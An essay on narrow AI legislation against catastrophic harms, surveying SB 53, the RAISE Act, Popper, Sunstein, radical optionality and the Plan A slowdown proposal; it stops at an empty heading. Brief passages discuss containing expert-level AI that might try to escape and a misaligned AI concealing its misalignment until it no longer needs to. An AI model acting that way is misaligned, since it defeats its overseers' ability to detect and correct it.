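# Minimal, targeted legislation against the worst AI outcomes

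## What minimal, targeted AI legislation means

Minimal, targeted AI legislation is law that tries to prevent a few of the worst things artificial intelligence could do, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and leaves nearly everything else about the technology alone. Such a narrow law contains no rules on hiring software, fake videos of politicians or lost jobs. Existing law may cover these, or lawmakers may address them later.

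Such statutes are a small part of AI law. According to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a guide for legislators, US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws to oversee frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. John Bailey compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

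### The word "keyhole"

The idea behind narrow laws is older than today's AI. Economists call it keyhole surgery, after operations done through a very small cut to lower the risk of complications. Tim Harford used the comparison in his book *The Undercover Economist*, writing that economists often want to target a policy problem as closely as possible and avoid anything more drastic. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, quoted the passage with approval in the Econlib blog post *keyhole surgery* (2005), though he thought Harford was being generous to economists. Harford's example was health care on the Singapore model, where people pay ordinary medical bills from savings accounts and insurance covers the catastrophic ones. A narrow AI law resembles this quite closely, with a common rule for the ruinous case and individual choice for the rest.

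Caplan then applied the idea to immigration, and was probably the first to use the term in that debate, according to openborders.info, a website on freer migration. He had noticed that critics of immigration make many different complaints but almost always propose the same remedy, which is to keep people out. His essay *Why should we restrict immigration?* (2012) matches each complaint with a less drastic remedy. If immigrants hurt American workers, the government could charge an admission fee and use the money to compensate those workers. If immigrants burden taxpayers, it could deny them benefits. Caplan's lecture notes, *Immigration Policy*, point out that American law already imposes a five-year wait for most federal benefits.

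Caplan's argument depends on the small remedy being good enough. He wrote that surgery is unjustified if a one-dollar pill would work equally well. If the pill works only half as well, surgery may still be justified. Milton Friedman had a similar doubt about a residence card that carried no right to welfare. In an exchange reproduced on openborders.info, he said the card would be fine if you could do it, but he did not believe you could.

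A keyhole intervention fixes one specific problem and disturbs as little else as possible, so anyone who proposes one has to say first what the problem is. For example, restricting migrants' benefits addresses the worry that they will bankrupt the welfare state, but someone worried about local inequality might want to expand those benefits instead. Specifying the problem is much harder for AI than for a welfare budget.

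A narrow law, in the sense used above, is a keyhole intervention aimed at the most severe harms. Not every keyhole intervention on AI meets that definition. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which extends performers' rights over their own voices to AI imitations, is about as limited as a statute can be, but it has nothing to do with disasters.

### Four stances

Legislators who face AI have at least four broad options, and a narrow law is one of them.

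Lawmakers could pass no new AI law and rely on existing criminal law. In September 2026 the US Attorney General, Todd Blanche, told reporters that "there's a lot of criminal laws" and that his department would investigate anybody associated with AI who violated them (Reuters, *Attorney General Blanche says DOJ would probe AI-related violations*, 2026). He did not think it was the department's role to regulate AI. Later that month, after reports that AI agents (programs that carry out many steps on their own) had targeted government websites, he rejected calls for new legislation on the same ground (Bacall, *AG Blanche rejects calls for new AI laws*, 2026). Criminal law deters people, but prosecutors mostly act after the harm is done, and they need a person or a company to charge.

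California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, is an example of a narrow AI law. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, a document on how they manage catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents. Developers that don't comply face civil penalties.

Legislators can regulate many uses of AI at once, as the European Union does. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It also lists high-risk uses that carry duties under the Act, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan. This breadth has caused delays. The European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for the technical standards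 behind the high-risk rules, which is partly why legislators postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

Or they can adopt a comprehensive plan, which describes a desirable long-run future with AI and the steps that lead to it. The main example is Plan A, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group known for its forecasts. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, calls Plan A a description of what people ought to do.

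The European law is much broader than California's, but it still sets rules for particular uses and models rather than laying out a path to a chosen future. The stances also overlap in practice. Someone who wants Plan A can support SB 53 as a stopgap, so support for a narrow bill is weak evidence that its supporters think a narrow bill is enough.

### Who holds the narrow position

The narrow position on AI seems to have no founding text, and its supporters do not seem to have adopted the word "keyhole". Several writers reached the position independently, so a reader has to piece it together from their separate works.

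Peter Salib, a legal scholar, is skeptical of AI regulation in general and considers many AI bills badly written and misguided. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (2025), he nevertheless argues for laws against AI disasters that could kill hundreds, thousands or millions of people. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in September 2025 that governments can do small things now but should not take ambitious steps while they know so little about the technology and its economics. He fears that early rules will lock society into a bad arrangement. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Winter and Bullock would also hold off on heavy regulation in the short term, but they want the government to use that time to build its ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear.

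People who want the smallest law that works can still disagree about particular bills. Ball opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic AI risk, then supported SB 53 a year later, in part because newer models had impressed him. Salib wrote his essay against Ball, Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein. He complained that they say they want targeted law but oppose the targeted bills that actually come up, with objections, such as vague terms and underfunded enforcers, that could apply to almost any statute. All three also favored a federal ban on state AI laws, which Salib thought would leave the country with no AI safety law.

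### What a narrow law leaves out

Curl and Rozenshtein sort the harms that people attribute to AI use into six categories. The table gives one example of each, and a legal response if their guide includes one.

| Category of harm | Example | Legal response |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | Deceptive AI-generated campaign videos | Disclaimer rules or bans in over half of US states |
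| Bias in automated decisions | Unfair outcomes in hiring or credit | Colorado's AI Act of 2024 |
| Privacy and surveillance | Police searches by facial recognition | Restrictions in Massachusetts |
| Economic harm and inequality from automation | Imitation of an artist's voice | Tennessee's ELVIS Act |
| Security threats | Help with biological or chemical weapons | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act |
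| Psychological harm | Chatbots that discourage a suicidal teenager from seeking help | Early state laws; lawsuits by families |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act, New York's similar law of December 2025, fall under security threats, one of the six categories in *Mapping AI Policy*, and cover only part of it. The category also includes fraudulent emails written by AI and attacks that steal a user's chat history, which are real harms but much smaller in scale than those narrow laws address. Curl and Rozenshtein set aside copyright and the environmental effects of training AI, so the six categories, if anything, understate how much a narrow law omits.

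Counting categories is a poor way to measure importance, though. A narrow law that worked could be worth more than good laws in all the other categories together, if the disasters it prevented were large enough. The harms it omits may still be regulated in other ways, as the right-hand column shows. Curl and Rozenshtein expect that lawmakers will need many separate AI bills, because no single one can deal with harms this different. That is compatible with the narrow position if each of the other bills must be justified separately, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that a narrow law is all the AI legislation anyone will ever need.

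### Catastrophic and existential

Legislators cannot directly measure how dangerous a model is before anyone has used it, so narrow laws rely on a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for the danger. A common proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It grows with the size of the model and the amount of data, and the developer can estimate it in advance. Another proxy is training cost. SB 1047 and the RAISE bill of 2025 both applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on training. Ball told Wiblin that compute thresholds will work less well over time and that lawmakers should regulate the companies instead.

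A catastrophic harm is one that exceeds a threshold set by statute, usually a number of deaths or an amount of damage. The RAISE bill, as Salib described it in June 2025, set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, roughly eighty million times the bill's death threshold.

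A law against the smaller disaster may do little to prevent extinction, even though it covers extinction, which passes any threshold of harm. The RAISE bill let the state's attorney general sue for between $10 million and $30 million, but no one could sue after an extinction, so the penalty can only help by deterring developers beforehand. The two disasters can also require different precautions. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to grow a pathogen doesn't protect against an AI system that its developers can no longer control.

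AI could also cause an existential catastrophe without a single great disaster at the start. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), contrasts a decisive route, on which a superintelligent system causes one sudden catastrophe, with an accumulative route, on which many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until some triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Each of the earlier disruptions could stay below a statutory threshold. The triggering event might exceed it, but by then the law would be too late to prevent the collapse. Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), describe a slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and other systems as AI takes over the work people did in them. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 warning that near-term choices might decide whether humanity ends up on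 such a path.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the slow-route scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, and concludes that gaps in their proposed mechanisms make such forecasts rather unlikely to come true. Both sides are reasoning about mechanisms with no past cases to check against, so neither deserves much confidence. Even if the critique is right, the problems with penalties and with uncontrollable systems remain, because they arise on the sudden route.

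### Three claims

Someone who wants lawmakers to pass a narrow law and then stop has to defend three claims:

1. Lawmakers can identify the worst harms in advance.
2. A small law can reduce them.
3. Leaving the rest open is better than planning it.

The claim about foresight has some support from the industry. Salib says that essentially every AI company agrees its technology could cause the disasters named in the RAISE bill. But that list might still be incomplete and miss, for example, the accumulative route. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that prevention matters most for irreversible harms, but it requires lawmakers to predict the harm, and a rule based on a prediction can easily cover too much.

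Caplan's question about the pill amounts to asking whether a small law reduces the danger. Salib's favored bills required companies to publish a plan and act reasonably, but let them choose their own precautions. This keeps the burden light, but the effect then depends on how the law changes what companies do.

The claim about leaving things open requires only that planning would go worse, so it can hold even if openness goes badly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues by analogy that trying to predict electricity or computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution would have been futile. In the same passage, it grants that people of the time would have gained something by imagining an industrial society and preparing for it, which is part of what people who write comprehensive plans say they are doing.

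Any one of the claims can be false without the others being false. A person who accepts the first two and rejects the third will vote for SB 53 and then ask for a plan. If the second is false, the third loses much of its appeal, because society keeps its choices open only if it gets through the period when the disasters might happen.

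## Arguments for legislating only against the worst outcomes

Four arguments, most of them older than the debate over AI, support a narrow law. Karl Popper held that people agree on evils more readily than on ideals, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein held that they can agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The other two arguments are based on the premises that lawmakers know little about the future and that some losses are permanent. All four are theoretical and provide no evidence about how real laws have performed, so their strength depends on whether their premises hold for AI.

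### Evils and ideals

Popper (1902–1994) was a philosopher of science who wrote his main political works around the Second World War and called them his "war effort". He opposed utopian social engineering, his name for attempts to remodel a whole society on a blueprint. He recommended piecemeal social engineering, which changes one institution at a time and goes after the most urgent evils. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* presents it, his argument runs roughly like this:

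1. Everyone knows misery from experience, so people can agree to fight it. They are much less likely to agree on what would make a society happy.
2. Society is too complicated for anyone to foresee the full effects of rebuilding it.
3. Reformers who change one institution at a time can see what each change did and correct their mistakes.
4. Therefore governments should reduce particular evils by small steps and should not try to build an ideal society.

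Popper also thought that large plans tend toward dictatorship. Rebuilding a society inconveniences many people for a long time, so the planners need the power to override complaints. Once they silence their critics, they no longer hear which parts of the plan are failing.

Popper's argument for piecemeal engineering over blueprints applies poorly to SB 53 and Plan A, even though SB 53 resembles piecemeal engineering and Plan A a blueprint. The problems start with his first premise. His examples of evils were poverty, unemployment, national oppression, war and disease, all familiar to his readers. Nobody has lived through a pandemic that an AI system helped to start. People can agree that such a pandemic would be terrible and still disagree about whether it is at all likely, and the case for a law depends on both questions.

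The third premise fails for the harms that a narrow law targets. Popper's method of trial and error works only if society survives the errors, so lawmakers can't use it to learn how to prevent extinction. The method is better suited to the smaller harms that a narrow law leaves out, such as biased hiring software, where lawmakers can see the results of one rule and then try another.

Karl Popper also had a moral reason for putting evils first. He wrote that there is a moral call to relieve suffering, but no similar call to make a contented person happier. This supports laws against pandemics, but it gives much less support to preventing extinction as such, because a painless extinction would end all suffering. The case for a law against existential catastrophe therefore needs a further premise, for example that the loss of future lives matters in itself.

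Alexander (2024) argues in *We can work it out* that Popper's choice between repairing one institution and rebuilding everything also leaves out a middle course. Solving one problem can make others better or worse, so a sensible reformer would look at connected problems together. Alexander pictures a landscape in which each point is a combination of policies and its height is how well society does under them. A piecemeal reformer always steps uphill and so stops at the first peak, which may be far lower than the highest one. To reach a higher peak, the reformer may have to go downhill for a while. Alexander's examples of the middle course are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and Clement Attlee's postwar reforms in Britain. Both governments had a picture of the society they wanted, but neither tried to rebuild everything.

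An AI law that reduces one risk may increase another. For example, requiring companies to guard their models against theft keeps the models away from terrorists, but it may also help a few companies keep a powerful technology to themselves.

Still, the landscape shows only that a higher peak may exist, not how to find it. Alexander agrees with Popper that planners cannot get the knowledge they would need to redesign everything, and cites the Soviet Union as evidence. Soviet planners measured a factory's success partly by how much raw material it used, so factories made chandeliers heavier and heavier, until they risked pulling out of the ceiling. A law that relies on a proxy risks the same problem on a smaller scale. Popper's argument is strong against detailed blueprints for a whole society. How much it counts against a comprehensive plan for AI depends on how much of society the plan would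 redesign.

### Agreement without a shared theory

Judges can agree on who should win a case without agreeing on a theory of the constitution. Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applied the idea to AI policy, where some researchers worry mainly about present problems such as biased algorithms and others about advanced systems that do not exist yet.

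Stix and Maas say the method suits questions where the underlying disagreement looks intractable and the practical need is urgent. Both conditions arguably hold for AI disasters, because experts are unlikely to agree soon on how probable extinction is and the technology is advancing quickly. One legislator might fear terrorists with pathogens, while another might fear AI systems that nobody can control. If both want developers to report dangerous incidents, they can pass that requirement without resolving their other disagreements.

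Stix and Maas think that failing to cooperate is harmful because policymakers may start to treat a divided field as a collection of interest groups. They cite nanotechnology as a warning, because a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003 left people with a caricature of the field. Their positive example is the community of scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s, kept to a few concrete policy goals, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 arms control treaty. Stix and Maas chose these cases as illustrations, and the cases don't show that unity caused the better outcome.

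This argument does not lead directly to a narrow law, however. Stix and Maas expect agreement on norms for publishing research that others could misuse, on military AI, on disinformation, and on tools for manipulating or watching citizens, most of which a narrow law would leave alone. Agreement is possible in each of these areas because both sides have their own reasons to want the same concrete measure. A law limited to mass deaths might attract less agreement, since it offers little to someone whose main worry is facial recognition.

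Vague wording is another risk. In Stix and Maas's example, a certification scheme with named safety tests is a real agreement, while a principle that developers should ensure responsible AI may only hide a dispute. A duty to act reasonably, like the one in the bills Salib favored, falls somewhere in between, because its sponsors agree on the wording but leave the courts to decide what it requires.

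Agreements like this can also break down without warning, because the parties never discussed where their agreement ends. If one legislator votes for SB 53 as a first step and another votes for it as the last, they will discover their disagreement at the next bill. An early deal on one policy can also end discussions that would have led both sides to prefer a different one. Stix and Maas therefore call such an agreement a stopgap. It gives lawmakers a reason to start with a narrow law, but not to oppose further legislation later.

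### Laws that outlast the guesses behind them

In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping. The personal computer made most of it obsolete almost immediately. Winter and Bullock use the act to illustrate how badly governments predict the course of a technology. The law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, turns the same worry into a general case against statutes about particular technologies:

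1. To write a good rule for a new technology, lawmakers need the technical facts. They also need to know how people in very different situations will use it and what risks those people would accept.
2. Lawmakers cannot know all this in advance, because people discover much of it only by trying things.
3. Statutes are hard to repeal, so a wrong guess goes on binding people long after it has turned out wrong.
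4. General law on matters such as negligence, fraud and defective products already covers most harms, and courts can adapt it case by case.
5. Therefore lawmakers should rarely write statutes for a particular technology.

The premises about knowledge come from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Dickinson illustrates them with alcohol. After at least a century of interest, researchers still can't say whether moderate drinking is good for people, bad or neither, so Dickinson sees little hope of writing wise rules for generative AI today.

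The comparison works better against broad laws than against narrow ones. Lawmakers writing a rule on drinking have to weigh health against pleasure for people with very different tastes, but they don't need a survey to know that people would rather not die in a pandemic. They still need technical knowledge, such as which models are dangerous and which precautions work, and narrow bills have relied on bad guesses about this. One was SB 1047's $100 million threshold. Winter and Bullock point out that within months of the bill's passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a leading reasoning model whose base model's final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

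Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, make the opposite complaint about training-compute thresholds, which they expect many more models to exceed than legislators intended. Both complaints can be right, since a fixed threshold can miss a dangerous model trained with little compute and also cover models that used more but aren't dangerous.

Dickinson's longest case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which started out narrow. Congress wrote it to target sophisticated criminals who broke into sensitive government systems. In 1996 it extended the law to nearly every computer connected to the internet and let private parties sue. Computers and smartphones then became common. The act forbade people to exceed their "authorized access", and a prosecutor could plausibly apply that to an employee who checked personal email at work against company policy.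 The Supreme Court rejected this broad reading only in 2021, by six votes to three, in the case of a police officer who had searched a license plate database for personal reasons.

A law against AI disasters could expand in two ways. Legislators could amend it to cover smaller harms, or ordinary models could come to meet its definitions. Unlike a compute threshold, a threshold based on the number of deaths gives some protection against the second, because mass death will not become an everyday occurrence the way computer use did.

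Narrow rules can also do harm outside the jurisdiction that adopts them. California once set a flammability standard for furniture fabric that targeted one serious danger, and it became in effect a national standard, according to Dickinson and Frazier. Manufacturers used flame retardants that people only later understood to be harmful to health.

Dickinson concludes that legal remedies "should come after the harm, not before the idea". Applied consistently, this would rule out SB 53 as well as the European AI Act, so a supporter of narrow laws can't use the argument from ignorance against comprehensive plans without limiting it. Dickinson and Frazier suggest a limit. They accept "targeted, temporary statutes", which would expire unless legislators renewed them, where truly novel, systemic risks emerge. Yet they criticize the RAISE bill in the same article, which is the habit Salib complained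 about.

Dean Ball has similar doubts but accepts small steps. His position is easiest to defend as a preference for robust measures, meaning ones that help in many possible futures. A requirement to report serious incidents is useful whether AI progress speeds up or stalls, whereas licensing the largest models is useful only if the dangerous models stay large. Robustness seems a better test of a rule than its size, because even a very small rule can depend entirely on one forecast, as the $100 million threshold did.

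### Losses that nobody can reverse

A remedy after the harm requires a court, a plaintiff and a defendant who can pay. Extinction would leave no plaintiff, and a company whose product contributed to a pandemic that killed millions could not come close to compensating the families. A supporter of narrow laws can therefore accept most of what Dickinson says about knowledge and still make an exception for irreversible harm. A mistaken statute does damage and is hard to repeal, but legislators can repeal it, so they should accept some risk of passing one to reduce the risk of permanent harm.

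Dickinson objects that the history of technological progress is not "a record of disasters narrowly averted by ...". That may be true of printing presses and elevators, but it is weak evidence about extinction, because if a technology had driven humans extinct, no one would be left to record it.

Sunstein's work supports both sides. Dickinson cites his warning that elected officials have strong incentives to answer excessive fear with laws that no rational accounting could justify. Sunstein also rejects the strong precautionary principle, which forbids an activity until someone proves it safe, because regulation carries risks of its own. But he defends a limited kind of precaution against catastrophic and irreversible harms. When regulators do not know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is, he argues, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later, because there is value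 in keeping that choice open until they know more (its "option value"). He also thinks catastrophes deserve special attention because politicians tend to put off precautions when the costs come now and the benefits much later.

Regulation can also cause permanent losses. Winter and Bullock mention the rules that made nuclear power too expensive to compete, which have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. Those deaths are irreversible, even though humanity survived and can still change the rules. The argument from irreversibility is therefore far stronger for legislating against existential catastrophe than for legislating against a disaster at the RAISE bill's threshold, where either regulating or not regulating can cause irreversible losses and lawmakers have to weigh them as they would any others.

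Some scholars treat extinction as infinitely bad, so that even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock consider this sound in theory but doubt that it has obvious implications for AI. A powerful AI system might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, which would make the value of building it infinite too. And if democracies restricted AI research, authoritarian states would almost certainly continue it, so the overall risk might not fall. Lawmakers therefore still have to judge whether a particular law would reduce the risk.

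### A worked example

A small calculation can show how ignorance and irreversibility combine. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose a narrow law costs *c* and lowers the probability of an irreversible loss *L* by *r*. On average it saves *rL*, so it is worth passing if *rL* is greater than *c*. For example, if *L* is 1,000, *r* is 0.01 (one percentage point) and *c* is 2, the law saves 10 on average, for a net gain of 8.

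Lawmakers could add a comprehensive plan to it. The plan gains *b* if it turns out to be right, which has probability *q*, and loses *l* otherwise. Its expected value is

*qb* − (1 − *q*)*l*

and this is negative whenever *q* is below *l*/(*b* + *l*). If *b* is 10 and *l* is 6, the switch comes at 6/16, or 0.375.

| Chance that the plan is right (*q*) | Expected value of the plan | Narrow law plus plan | Better choice |
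|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −2 | 6 | Narrow law alone (8) |
| 0.375 | 0 | 8 | No difference |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | Both |

The narrow law alone is therefore best when *rL* exceeds *c* and *q* is below *l*/(*b* + *l*). A plan can be worth adding even if it is more likely to be wrong than right. With these numbers, a 40% chance of being right is enough.

So far, lawmakers have had to adopt the plan now or never. Suppose instead that they can wait until they know whether it is good, but cannot undo it once they start. At *q* = 0.5, adopting it now is worth 2. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, because they will go ahead only if the plan is good. The difference of 3 is the option value. But if the chance to act disappears in the meantime with probability *s*, waiting is worth 5(1 − *s*), which is better than acting now only while *s* is below 0.6. People who expect AI to transform society within a few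 years will tend to think *s* is high, which may partly explain why they are impatient to act.

The example's weakest assumption is that the plan has no effect on the irreversible loss. If the plan lowered the probability of that loss by a further 0.6 percentage points, it would save another 6 on average, and adding it would be worthwhile at any *q* above zero. If it raised the probability by 0.4 points, *q* would have to exceed 0.625 for the plan to be worth adding. The answer depends on these effects, but nobody can measure them to a tenth of a percentage point. A very large *L* strongly supports a narrow law, but it supports anything else that lowers the same risk just as strongly. Someone who wants to stop at the narrow law has to believe that going further would do little to prevent the catastrophe or would make it more likely.

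### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock propose a strategy of keeping options open, which they call radical optionality. They assume that AI could bring a change on the scale of the industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what AI systems will be able to do by then or how best to govern them. They also assume that a technology this important to the military will eventually need some government oversight, and that governments need years to build the ability to provide it. If these assumptions are right, governments should regulate little for now but prepare extensively for later oversight.

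This approach differs from simply waiting in its assumption about lead times. Institutions often fail to notice exponential growth until late. For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry went on growing at roughly 25% a year. A government that hires its first AI experts after the danger has become obvious would probably be too late to use them well.

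Most of the proposed measures would require little work from companies. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, and the government later dropped, would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Winter and Bullock want to revive this kind of reporting, and they also support independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models and security standards against theft. They would let an agency define "frontier model" because an agency can revise a definition faster than a legislature can pass a new bill. They also want governments to hire far more technical staff, perhaps including a reserve corps of private experts for emergencies.

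Winter and Bullock's radical claim is that governments should be ready to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on these preparations. Even if a measure had a 95% chance of being useless, they think the 5% chance that it helps would justify its cost many times over.

Whether radical optionality is still minimal depends on what one is trying to keep small. It places little burden on AI companies and forbids few things, but it would expand the state considerably. Its goal is also much wider than preventing one specified danger, since the new staff and powers would be there to deal with whatever comes.

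The reasoning about cost also can't help a government choose among proposals. If a 5% chance of being useful justifies almost any expense, it justifies nearly every proposal. Even if money is plentiful, political capital is limited, and a legislator who uses it on one AI bill may have none left for the next.

A more worrying objection is that regulators with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that elected officials should supervise the agencies, and that most of the measures they propose gather information and would be hard to abuse. They leave out broader emergency powers, partly because of the contract dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic. In their view, the government appears to have used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against a domestic company. Giving the government more options can leave everyone else with fewer,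 so the option value of a measure depends partly on who will be able to use it.

It also depends on somebody recognizing when to use it. Winter and Bullock propose that governments act once the need for regulation becomes clear, but admit they can't guarantee that everyone will agree on when that is.

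## The objection that prevention needs a picture of a good future

A government that keeps its options open will eventually have to choose one, and to do that it needs some idea of what it wants. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed to Plan A, makes this point against small measures in *Introducing Plan A*. He thinks proposals to regulate AI a little more, regulate it a little less, or react to events as they come up are not enough, partly because AI may move too fast, but also because regulating or reacting requires you "to know what you're aiming for". In his view, people can't even picture AI going well.

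He therefore wants readers to treat Plan A as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes to ban data centers, weaken safety rules to compete with China or retrain workers, readers should ask whether the politician has a vision of where AI development ends up, and whether it is as good as Plan A. He also cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then shapes the future.

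### What Plan A proposes

Plan A is probably the most detailed comprehensive plan for AI. It has six authors, led by Thomas Larsen. The best known is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project. They wrote it as a story, about 90 pages long, in which the American government makes good choices and other governments behave as the authors expect them to. In their announcement, *AI 2040*, they call it a recommendation and not a prediction. The story is about delaying superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything and also faster and cheaper, from 2030 to 2040. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, goes through it chapter by chapter. The main steps are these:

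| Year | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| 2027–28 | Congress passes a transparency act that changes little, and AI dominates the presidential election |
| 2029 | The US and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and pause new training |
| 2030 | Research resumes under shared rules |
| 2032 | The economy grows by about 50% in a single year |
| 2035 | Development pauses when AI matches top human experts in every field |
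| 2040 | People hand many institutions over to AI systems, and a careful advance to superintelligence begins |

The US and China don't trust each other, so under the deal each would inspect nearly all of the other's AI chips. The authors think China would agree partly because it is losing the race, which makes an enforced tie attractive. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Kokotajlo gave four principles for what follows:

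1. Buy time, by preventing the very rapid progress that could begin once AI systems do AI research.
2. Make research transparent. Companies publish almost everything about how they train their models, while customers' conversations stay private.
3. Spread AI widely, so that many companies and countries have the best models.
4. Keep progress reversible. Computing power will go on growing during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, a new race would be much faster than the old one. Governments would therefore destroy the data centers built since the deal.

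The two countries jointly raise a ceiling on how capable new models may be. They stop raising it near the level of top human experts because, as Scott Alexander explains, guarded data centers and constant monitoring could probably contain such systems even if they tried to escape. The same methods would not contain a superintelligence. During the pause, enormous numbers of these expert-level systems would work on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want.

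The authors don't expect Plan A to be safe, or even to be adopted. Hamamoto reports that Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, gives it a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI and a 42% chance of leading to a great future if governments attempt it from 2029. Lifland's figures for a race at nearly full speed are 25% and 10%, though Lifland has little confidence in any of the exact numbers. The authors put the chance that governments will adopt Plan A at 3% to 15% in Hamamoto's account, and at 5% to 20% in the interview. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it is still good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

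### When a law needs a goal

Scott Alexander's claim is too strong as a general rule. A city can forbid arson without agreeing on what the city should look like in fifty years. A legislature can forbid companies from selling a model that provides instructions for growing a pathogen, whatever it hopes AI will be doing in 2040. Both bans are meant to be permanent, so their supporters need no purpose beyond preventing the harm.

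A pause is different, because somebody has to decide when it ends. Scott Alexander gives several reasons why Plan A can't just freeze AI progress. The deal might break down, as arms control deals often do. The START treaties lasted for decades but expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. A hidden project might catch up. As chips and algorithms improve, smaller and smaller groups could train dangerous models. The world would also still face other risks, such as nuclear war, that advanced AI might help reduce. He concludes that a slowdown has to achieve its purpose within a decade or two, and planning for that requires saying what the purpose is.

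The argument is therefore good for measures that steer the whole course of AI development, but it has little force against a rule that developers must report dangerous incidents. Even a pause could have a much more modest goal than Plan A's, for example a reliable way to tell whether an AI system is trustworthy. Nobody needs to know the size of the citizen's dividend in 2035 to aim for that. (Plan A puts it at about $1 million for each American adult.)

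### Krier's case for muddling through

Séb Krier, who works at an AI company and used to work for the UK government, raised nine objections to Plan A soon after it appeared. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes and answers them. According to Hamamoto, its tone was later softened and two claims were withdrawn.

Krier mainly objects to large advance plans. He says that governments usually write strategies that leave many options open, whereas Plan A is a step-by-step guide derived from first principles. He thinks such a guide might suit a very narrow question, but for something as broad as AI and the economy it ends up like central planning, "bakes in too much" and leaves too little room for trial and error. His view is very close to the narrow position, since he prefers muddling through, as societies always have, except for "a narrow set of risks such as biosecurity" that deserve precautions.

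He also argues that researchers understand AI models much better than they did a few years ago because companies kept building them. He thinks the world would be in a far worse place if everyone had stopped at GPT-2, an early and weak OpenAI model.

The authors answer that they want trial and error too. Regulators would set "a low floor" by banning the most obviously dangerous research practices, and private companies could try their own approaches to alignment above it. The slowdown would give everyone ten more years to experiment with AI systems and with ways of regulating them. In a race, developers might get a few months to make mistakes before they had to trust their AI systems with the rest of the work. The authors agree with Krier about GPT-2, and say this is why they would keep developing AI until it is about as capable as people can control.

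But a low floor is only part of Plan A, which also has a ceiling on capabilities, limits on computing power and robots, and compulsory publication of research. A commenter on the authors' reply said that transparency might give policymakers more room to adjust and still be a very big change to make at the start. One of the authors conceded in the same discussion that Plan A gives governments a larger role in AI than they have now, which is a disadvantage if they do it badly. Each country would regulate its own companies and so could experiment with domestic rules, but the shared ceiling would be much harder to adjust because two rival powers would have to agree.

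Like Popper's small steps, Krier's alternative relies on trial and error, which works only if people notice their errors and survive them. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo said that a very capable misaligned AI might realize it is misaligned and conceal this until it no longer needs to. Muddling through would then look successful until the disaster. Hidden misalignment would also spoil some of Plan A's experiments, although researchers would be studying systems they could probably still contain.

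This dispute stems from a disagreement about which dangers matter most. On the Lawfare podcast in August 2026, Kokotajlo ranked the problems that superintelligence would bring. He put loss of control first, followed by concentration of power, a third world war, lost jobs and, last, terrorists with bioweapons and similar threats. Krier's one example of a risk that justifies precaution is thus at the bottom of Kokotajlo's list. A biosecurity law could work perfectly without reducing the other four problems.

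Krier also fears governments more than companies. He points out that the worst horrors came more often from states than from commerce, and he worries about giving governments network taps and the ability to shut down most training. The authors reply that an American president can already take control of an AI company under the Defense Production Act or destroy its revenue with export controls. The taps they propose are meant to show the public and other governments what the US government can already see. This answers only part of the worry, because the public might see an abuse of power and still be unable to stop it.

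### Ngo and 1a3orn on the plan's design

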